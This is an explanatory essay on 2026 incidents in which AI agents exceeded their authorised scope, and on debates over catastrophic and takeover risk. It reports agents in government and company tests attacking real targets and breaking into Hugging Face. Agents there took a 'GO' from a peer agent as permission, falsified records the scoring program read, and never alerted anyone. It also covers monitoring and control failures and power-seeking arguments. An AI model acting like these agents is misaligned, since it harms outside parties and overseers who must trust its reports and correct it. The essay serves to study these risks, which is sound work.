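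AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported no unsanctioned actions by the other five models, which had 44 runs combined.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026) warns against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI. AISI had removed protections to test the limits of what the models could do, and most users never see a model in that state.

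### Four explanations

The agents may simply have misunderstood their limits, as Higdon believes. In late July, before METR or OpenAI published their investigations, Fortune (2026) also suggested that the OpenAI agents might not have seen their work as cheating.

Misunderstanding could reasonably explain some of what happened in AISI's test. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because it had not been clear that a model trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents also went beyond that scope in other runs, where they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI could not establish when an agent treated its targets as real people and when as part of the exercise.

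OpenAI's agents had clearer instructions. They were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway. Their evidence comes from each agent's *chain of thought*, the working notes a model writes before it acts. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside its scope, then gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

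Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that described the break-in in its notes as "clearly unethical". The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. METR (2025) had already reported a milder version of this behaviour, in which models cheated on its tests while aware that users did not want them to.

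"Recognised" and "aware" here mean only that an agent wrote the limit in its notes before crossing it. The notes may not show what caused the action, but they do show that the agent had not lost track of the rule. They are better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, like the one Replit's agent gave for deleting a database.

The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues searched only 10 to 30 records to assess whether agents understood they were doing something unintended. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions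 except what they flagged.

Another explanation is that people were to blame. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own will. In its account, the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, in a poorly secured system with the usual safeguards switched off.

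OpenAI's own account of its supervision supports much of this. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. An alert finally exposed the agents on 19 July, eight days after they had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to the same gaps in monitoring and governance.

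This explanation and METR's are more compatible than they first appear. Training that rewards undetected cheating can give an agent a habit of crossing limits, as people who fear catastrophe have long warned. Their argument requires only that the agent keep working towards the score when its instructions forbid the method, not that it have a will of its own. Breakthrough Journal is right that every high-profile incident of this kind happened during training or testing. Ordinary products have also exceeded their authority, as when OpenAI's Operator bought eggs without asking, but with much smaller consequences.

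OpenAI concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. AISI's list of contributing factors includes a persistent agent, a hard or misconfigured task, open internet access and inadequate monitoring. Few people would deny that all of these mattered, but their remedies differ, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributed.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

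Each explanation implies a different remedy and a different forecast:

| Main cause | What should reduce violations | What to expect from more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents misread their limits | Stating the limits clearly | Fewer violations, as misreadings become rarer |
| Agents recognise their limits and cross them | Training that rewards stopping, or using a different model | No automatic improvement, and possibly more damage each time |
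| People configure and supervise agents badly | Solvable tasks, better isolation and live monitoring | Safety only if controls improve as fast as the models |
| Several of these at once | A combination of measures | Progress on one cause while another gets worse |

Since the summer, researchers have tried a version of each of the first three remedies.

To test whether clearer information would help, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far in the July exercise, then let it continue. AISI edited some versions of the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often with the edited summaries. When AISI asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model sometimes agreed that it would, then attacked anyway.

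Mythos 5 also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards whatever lets the model continue its task. A system that was merely confused should sometimes have made the opposite mistake and stopped. Misunderstanding is hard to separate from disregard here, because Mythos 5 did misread its situation, but always in a way that favoured the attack. Better information did not correct the misreading.

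How often the attack occurred depended heavily on the model. Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in Mythos 5's record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in between 0% and 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. All four models faced a similar situation, so a bad set-up alone cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. The percentages do not predict how often it would attack in a fresh run, because each replay started partway through an exercise that had already gone wrong.

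The set-up also made a large difference. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the company's systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Outsiders have not confirmed either claim, and it is easier to design a monitor to catch a known incident than to catch future ones.

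Even safeguards that make attacks 100 times rarer may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. Suppose 2% of agents would attack an outside system without safeguards, and 0.02% would with them. A company running 50,000 agents would still expect ten to try. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others.

These results suggest a combination of causes. The model and the set-up each changed the rate of violations a great deal, while telling Mythos 5 more about its target did not. Misunderstanding may still have started some of the trouble in AISI's test, but it is a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the agents there knew whose computers they were allowed to attack, even though they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them.

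Nobody outside OpenAI has established how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine what drove such incidents and how training produced the behaviour. METR's August investigation of OpenAI did not cover that question.

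### Whether more capable models will behave better

Two sets of results seem to conflict. The Princeton group found that newer agents broke fewer rules on customer-service tasks. But in an AISI simulation published in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

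The two settings differ in what an agent gains by breaking a rule. A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong amount has also done its job badly, so better skills should reduce violations. In a hacking exercise, a forbidden route may be the quickest way to succeed, and better skills make more of those routes usable. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's hacking filters and tested a pre-release version of Astra. The Princeton group did not test Astra, so comparing the two studies cannot show how the same model behaves in both settings.

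The simulation's results may also reflect skill more than willingness, because they count completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted a forbidden attack in 30% of runs. If the older one succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and the newer one in nearly all, the completion rates would be about 6% and 29%, even though both were equally willing. Separate figures for attempts and successes would settle this.

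Growing skill would still be dangerous even if models' willingness stayed the same. In December, AISI reported on a test in which it had told models to break into a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

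The models had permission to attack that network, so their success is not evidence that they ignore limits. The network also had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a company that relies on a barrier to contain its agents has to assume that the next model may get through it. The Axios article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

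In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision counts against the idea that obedience improves automatically with each new version. It does not show that GPT-6.1 was worse than earlier models, since OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard after the summer. Outsiders would need results for several versions on the same test to know whether the model was worse.

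The incidents only partly support the fear of losing control. Stuart Russell argued that resources and access help with almost any aim. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 Hugging Face attackers, and the notes of 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The agents also worked hard to falsify the records they expected the scoring program to read.

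However, the agents seldom tried to hide from people, and they did not put their own survival first. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. Russell's argument is consistent with this, since it treats staying on as useful only when it serves an aim, and several of these agents had concluded that they had little chance of passing anyway. Still, giving up a run to help other agents beat a test is different from resisting shutdown in order to take over.

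### Being capable and staying within permission

One exchange at Hugging Face shows how an agent can fail at the third part of contextual understanding, grasping what it has authority to do. An agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's computers wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent celebrated in its notes that "GO authorization arrived" and went ahead.

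The agent had the skill to break into a company's computers, and it had correctly identified what it was not allowed to do. It then accepted permission from another agent that had no right to give it. It is hard to tell whether the agent misjudged who could authorise the attack or used the message as an excuse.

OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is broken, which addresses both possibilities. AISI has focused mainly on restrictions that do not depend on the model's judgement. It resumed most of its tests only after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

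On 16 October, three US government agencies adopted a definition that also does not depend on an agent's reasons. Their voluntary guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker having directed it. This makes incidents easier to record and compare, because an investigator can establish that an agent exceeded its authority before working out why. It also means that a company should not treat an agent's skill as evidence that it can be trusted with permissions, since a very capable agent can still misjudge what it is allowed to do or knowingly exceed it.

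## Whether a speculative risk can be set aside

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed limits they had written down themselves, but nobody has seen an AI system try to disempower humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not impose drastic restrictions to prevent something so uncertain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that uncertainty is a reason to prepare. Both sides want governments to do more to limit the damage AI can cause. They disagree mainly about measures that would help if AI became uncontrollable but could otherwise do harm.

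### Asteroids and paperclips

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle the question. This test is narrower than asking whether anyone has observed how the harm would come about. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but it was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable people and events are.

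Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative AI risk they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced system does enormous damage by acting against the intentions of its makers or users. In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give such a system that much power. They argue that a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it before trusting it with anything important. A cleverer system might hide its aims, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

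The asteroid case supports studying a speculative risk more than ignoring it, because astronomers kept measuring until they had an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such risks should be studied, and want governments to fund research and monitoring. But the astronomers could wait safely because the possible impact was seven years away. With a deceptive AI system, researchers might not find out whether the risk was real until the catastrophe happened.

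### Preparing for damage instead of predicting it

Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can use records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such records or rules. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and people disagree about how bad extinction would be. They add that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

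They prefer *resilience*, which means acting in advance so that shocks do less damage. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into giving up their passwords. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but email filters, safer browsers and staff training can help whether a person or a machine wrote the message. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that resilience also matters for gradual harms.

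They sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building the knowledge and expertise needed for good policy, for instance by funding research on risks;
- preparing for specific dangers, with early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes releasing open models and making powerful AI widely available for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while being ready to change course. This group does depend on a forecast, because the measures would be a mistake if superintelligence arrived sooner than they expect.

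The opposite approach, *nonproliferation*, limits who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would concentrate power in a few companies and make many products depend on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. In their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that restricting access might give defenders some extra time.

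They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, several agencies and many businesses to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This is a serious problem for their own proposal, because a policy protects no one if governments can't carry it out. Resilience also can't help people recover from extinction, as paper records may help a hospital get through a week without its computers. It can reduce the risk of extinction only by making an attack harder or stopping a smaller disaster from growing.

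In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in AI as Normal Technology, agreeing that governments spend far too little on preventing severe biological and cyber disasters. A 2019 report by a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments have funded only a fraction of what is needed, even since COVID-19. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought Dario Amodei's fear that agents could take over the entire internet was worth studying, though somewhat exaggerated in its wording.

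Narayanan and Kapoor called warnings of human extinction sincere but wrong and counterproductive. They think AI amplifies dangers that already exist, and they question whether more urgent public warnings lead to better policy. They reject the scenario in which a superintelligent system escapes control, along with the sweeping restrictions proposed to prevent it, but they do not set aside catastrophic risk as a whole.

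### The argument for acting early

The AI Futures Project argues that no clear line separates speculative risks from others. Nuclear war is supposed to be a non-speculative risk, yet forecasters disagree about it too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters also differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Both nuclear risk and AI risk could depend decisively on unknown facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The AI Futures Project also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

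This is a good objection to treating speculative risks as a separate category, but differences of degree can still matter. Nuclear weapons exist, people have used them, and historians can study crises that nearly led to war. There is no comparable history to study for an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor could give up their category and still ask for stronger evidence before a government imposes a more restrictive policy.

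The AI Futures Project's second objection is that neglecting a speculative risk can be disastrous even if "speculative risk" is a sensible category. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about COVID-19. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought the very bad scenarios unlikely because the world usually does not change that quickly. The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to the base-raters. In its view, people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain they were safe.

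The comparison with COVID-19 is imperfect, because doctors could already count patients and earlier viruses had caused pandemics. The AI Futures Project replies that many people still dismissed a pandemic as unproven. One correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings come true, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. It asks only that people use their best judgement when they cannot be sure.

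The two sides also disagree about how far ahead to plan. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for computers, so they see no need to plan beyond the next stage of AI. The AI Futures Project guesses that this might mean waiting 50 to 100 years, though Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date. It argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even that far ahead, because problems such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing would have been easier to limit if people had acted decades ago.

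In those examples, though, useful steps such as prescribing fewer antibiotics or building more houses are fairly clear. Acting early is harder to justify when people do not know which measures will work. The examples therefore support preparations that require few resources and are easy to reverse more than a permanent licensing system. The two sides largely agree on such preparations, and both favour transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

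### A certain harm against a small chance of disaster

One way to compare the two kinds of risk is to calculate the *expected loss*, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that present AI systems are certain to cause 10,000 deaths a year, and that each year there is a small chance of an AI disaster that would kill 100 million people. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the probability:

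| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths per year from the disaster | Compared with the certain harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | Ten times as many |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | The same |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | A tenth as many |

A hundredfold change in the probability reverses the ranking. It would take a long time to learn from experience which row is correct, because even with a yearly chance of 0.1%, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 99%.

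The size of the disaster is just as uncertain. If it killed all 8 billion people alive today, a yearly chance of one in 800,000 would make the expected deaths equal to the certain harm. People who also count everyone who might have lived in the future get a much larger loss. If they put it at a thousand trillion lives, a yearly chance of one in a billion would mean an expected loss of a million lives a year, a hundred times the certain harm.

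Many people refuse to base decisions on tiny probabilities, because anyone could then win an argument by inventing a large enough disaster. This is a strong objection to the claim that extinction should come first however unlikely it is. It doesn't apply to Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10% within a decade, so anyone who disagrees with him has to dispute that estimate.

The calculation also leaves out whether anyone can reduce the risk. Suppose the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 5% of the certain harm, or 500 deaths a year. The second is a licensing law for advanced AI, which officials think has a 60% chance of cutting the expected deaths from a disaster by 1%, or 1,000 a year, and a 40% chance of increasing them by the same amount. The law's expected benefit is 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4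 × 1,000 = 200 deaths prevented a year. The first programme is therefore better, even though the expected loss from the disaster is ten times the certain harm.

If the officials were 90% sure that the law would help, it would prevent 800 expected deaths and become the better choice. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions could make catastrophe more likely by creating single points of failure. The AI Futures Project thinks central control can be an advantage in a crisis, and asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. People who agree about the size of the risk can therefore still disagree about the law.

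### Where the probabilities come from

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because people were unable to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The means were higher, at about 16% and 19%, because a minority gave very high figures. Small differences between these estimates mean very little, since the narrower question produced the higher answer.

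In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' figure is about 0.005% a year, while Hubinger's is more than 1%, over 200 times as high. But even 0.005% of 8 billion people is 400,000 expected deaths a year, far more than the 10,000 in the invented example, so the certain harm would not come first even on the lower forecast. Someone who wanted to put it first would have to argue that the true probability is much lower, that nothing can be done about the risk, or, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that none of these numbers is a sound basis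 for policy.

Some forecasters break the risk into steps. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. He considered whether powerful agents would be feasible, whether people would have strong incentives to build them, whether safe ones would be much harder to make, whether some would seek power, whether this would lead to the disempowerment of all humanity, and whether that would be a catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

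0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Writing out the steps lets other people see which guess they dispute, though it does not make the guesses more accurate. Someone who put the chance of power-seeking at 6.5% instead of 65% would get a total of about 0.5% instead of his original 5%.

Critics also question whether people who build AI are the right people to ask about extinction. Talking Points Memo agrees with Gary Marcus that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine the extinction event starting. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, and complains that journalists accept such statements too readily. Agreement between two experts is weaker evidence than it seems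 if both rely on the same argument.

Another criticism is that extinction is the wrong thing to estimate. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* discusses a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. A government that planned only for extinction could fail to prepare for a disaster that nearly everyone would want to prevent.

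### Whether powerful systems would seek to take over

In June 2026, Thorstad criticized the power-seeking step in Carlsmith's argument in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. That step relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea behind Stuart Russell's coffee robot that some means help with almost any aim. Thorstad (2026) argued that this idea is too weak to support a forecast of catastrophe. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would probably want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

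Thorstad doubts that ordinary training errors would produce such extreme aims. Russell imagined a system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. That answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because in the British government's test Mythos 5 sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. But Thorstad is right that people cannot assume a very capable system would understand its instructions as crudely as a simple game-playing program does.

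He also examined a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, there are four possible outcomes. An agent that shuts down gets one of them, while an agent that stays on can choose among the other three. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 75% chance that its favourite is one of those three. So under most possible sets of preferences, the agent does better by staying on.

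Thorstad replies with a case he calls Dreamland, in which the designers replace the single "off" outcome with 100 harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent's favourite would then be harmless in 100 of 103 cases, or about 97%. If the argument is sound, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do. Developers also do not pick a system's preferences at random. A person walking past an old lady could harm her in many ways and help her in only a few, but that does not make him likely to harm her.

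Turner and colleagues' result also concerns shutdown, and Thorstad notes that a system could avoid being switched off without seeking to rule anyone. His paper shows that two leading arguments do not establish the conclusions people have drawn from them, but not that the risk is small. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but a single sufficiently capable one might be enough. Anyone who argues this has to explain why such a system is likely to appear and why neither people nor other AI systems would stop it.

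### How many chances people would have to stop it

Some critics think people would have many opportunities to prevent a takeover. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, said that people would notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off. By 2023, however, he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' view as a series of checkpoints at which people could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or shut it down if it became dangerous.

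Several checkpoints are much safer than one if they fail independently. If each of the five had a 20% chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03%. But one cause could make several fail at once. Competition might lead companies to build the system, connect it to everything and ignore early signs of trouble. If the five checkpoints always failed together, the chance of all five failing would still be 20%.

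Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists offer little protection. They argue that such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could acquire money, hack into weapons facilities and make copies of itself. This reply is partly circular, because a system could outperform people at most intellectual tasks and still lack the information, time or equipment to defeat every safeguard.

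Pinker similarly argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that if progress continues, later models will at some point surpass people. That supports the prediction that very capable systems will arrive but does not establish that they could get past every checkpoint.

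Deciding not to build such a system is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading AI company joined the pause that campaigners requested in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, so a company can stop at a checkpoint even when it has a commercial reason to continue. But before that year's Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had restarted a test without understanding what the agents were doing.

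Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about a paperclip-fetching robot depends on a similar checkpoint, since they expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before giving it important ones. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users often determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and it thinks most of this use bypassed the doctors' institutions. It also mentions that, after a 2025 update, the chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler" before its makers briefly took it down.

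### Whether people are the real danger

Another reason to set takeover scenarios aside is that AI seems dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious. A reckless company might release a system too early, or a terrorist might use one to design a weapon. On this view, governments should try to curb these weaknesses, which would also reduce many ordinary harms, and need not spend much on imagining a rebellious superintelligence.

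Swoboda and colleagues agree that better human decisions would prevent many serious risks, but they deny that this makes research on AI takeovers unnecessary. Such research may be needed to find out which human mistakes matter most. For example, a company that has never considered whether a model might behave differently during tests would not know that trusting the test results could be a mistake.

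They also warn that the argument can become trivial. Several research teams might each act responsibly and still create a danger when someone combines their work. If failing to foresee this also counts as a human weakness, then every technological accident is a human failure, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, blaming people would not help OpenAI divide its spending between better monitoring and changes to how it trains its agents.

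Some human weaknesses may also be impossible to remove. Leading researchers such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one group of experts must be fundamentally wrong, as Swoboda and colleagues note. This makes it hard to rely on both the human-frailty argument and the checkpoints argument, because people who are too careless to be trusted with AI may also be too careless to stop it at the right moment. Safeguards would then have to work even when nobody is paying attention, for instance by cutting off an agent's access automatically when it leaves its assigned network.

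## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms

The distraction argument is that concern about existential risk takes attention or resources away from the harms AI is already causing. Even someone who takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously might accept this argument and wish that people talked about catastrophe less. Experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings make people worry less about present harms. The effect on funding and legislation is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what donors and legislators would have done without the warnings.

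### What the argument has to show

Suppose a senator's adviser spends 20 hours a week on biased hiring software and does no other work on AI. A warning about extinction leads him to spend five hours a week on loss of control over AI. The warning has crowded out work on a present harm if he takes those hours from hiring software, but not if he takes them from farm policy. If the senator hires a second adviser because AI now seems important, hiring software may get more hours than before.

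The argument therefore depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the warning, and before-and-after figures can mislead. If a popular new chatbot would have raised the hours spent on hiring software to 30 without the warning, but they rose only to 25, the warning may have taken away five hours even though the total went up.

Calling concern about catastrophe a "distraction" also implies that present harms matter more. Someone who stops answering letters to deal with a gas leak has not been distracted. Similarly, if a catastrophe is likely enough, and five hours of work a week would help to prevent it, an adviser who spends those hours on it has chosen well. Evidence that warnings about catastrophe divert resources from present harms would therefore not settle which risk deserves them.

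The answer may also differ between public worry, press coverage, funding and law. People can worry about both risks at once, but a news programme has only one lead story, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both.

### What people worry about after reading of extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. Most were American, but half of those in the second experiment were British.

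One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

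The extinction headlines had these effects:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
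| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but very nearly |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few could look significant by chance.

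One result, from the second experiment, does point towards distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. The third and largest experiment did not repeat this result. Based on its figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction remains possible but a large one is unlikely. Hoes made a more cautious claim than the paper's title does when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

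In the third experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments cannot show how extinction warnings affect budgets or legislation. Participants read five headlines in a few minutes, while a minister may hear about extinction from advisers, lobbyists and journalists for months. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a regulator with money for one new inspector has to choose between them. The control group had already lived through the extinction warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured only the effect of a little more coverage. That effect could be small even if the earlier warnings had changed people's priorities.

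Polling from September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, shows a similar pattern. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that the pollster David Shor found 80% of American voters thought widespread job losses from AI were at least somewhat likely within five to ten years, while 64% said the same of a possible threat to humanity's survival. Worry about jobs remained more common than worry about extinction during the most intense burst of extinction coverage so far, though these figures don't show whether more people would have worried about jobs without that coverage.

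People can worry about AI without treating it as a priority. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or the advancement of technology as the most important issue. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Both kinds of AI risk could therefore gain political attention without taking any from each other, because most of the attention they could gain is now on other subjects, such as prices or health care.

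### The resignation and the break-ins

Narayanan and Kapoor think the press favours extinction over better-grounded concerns. They say the agent break-ins of summer 2026 produced only "a smattering of headlines", while Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew orders of magnitude more attention. Their explanation is that hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is frightening and easy to grasp. They add that AI safety campaigners were eager to talk to journalists, and that many people were shocked to learn that executives who feared a catastrophe were still racing to build the technology.

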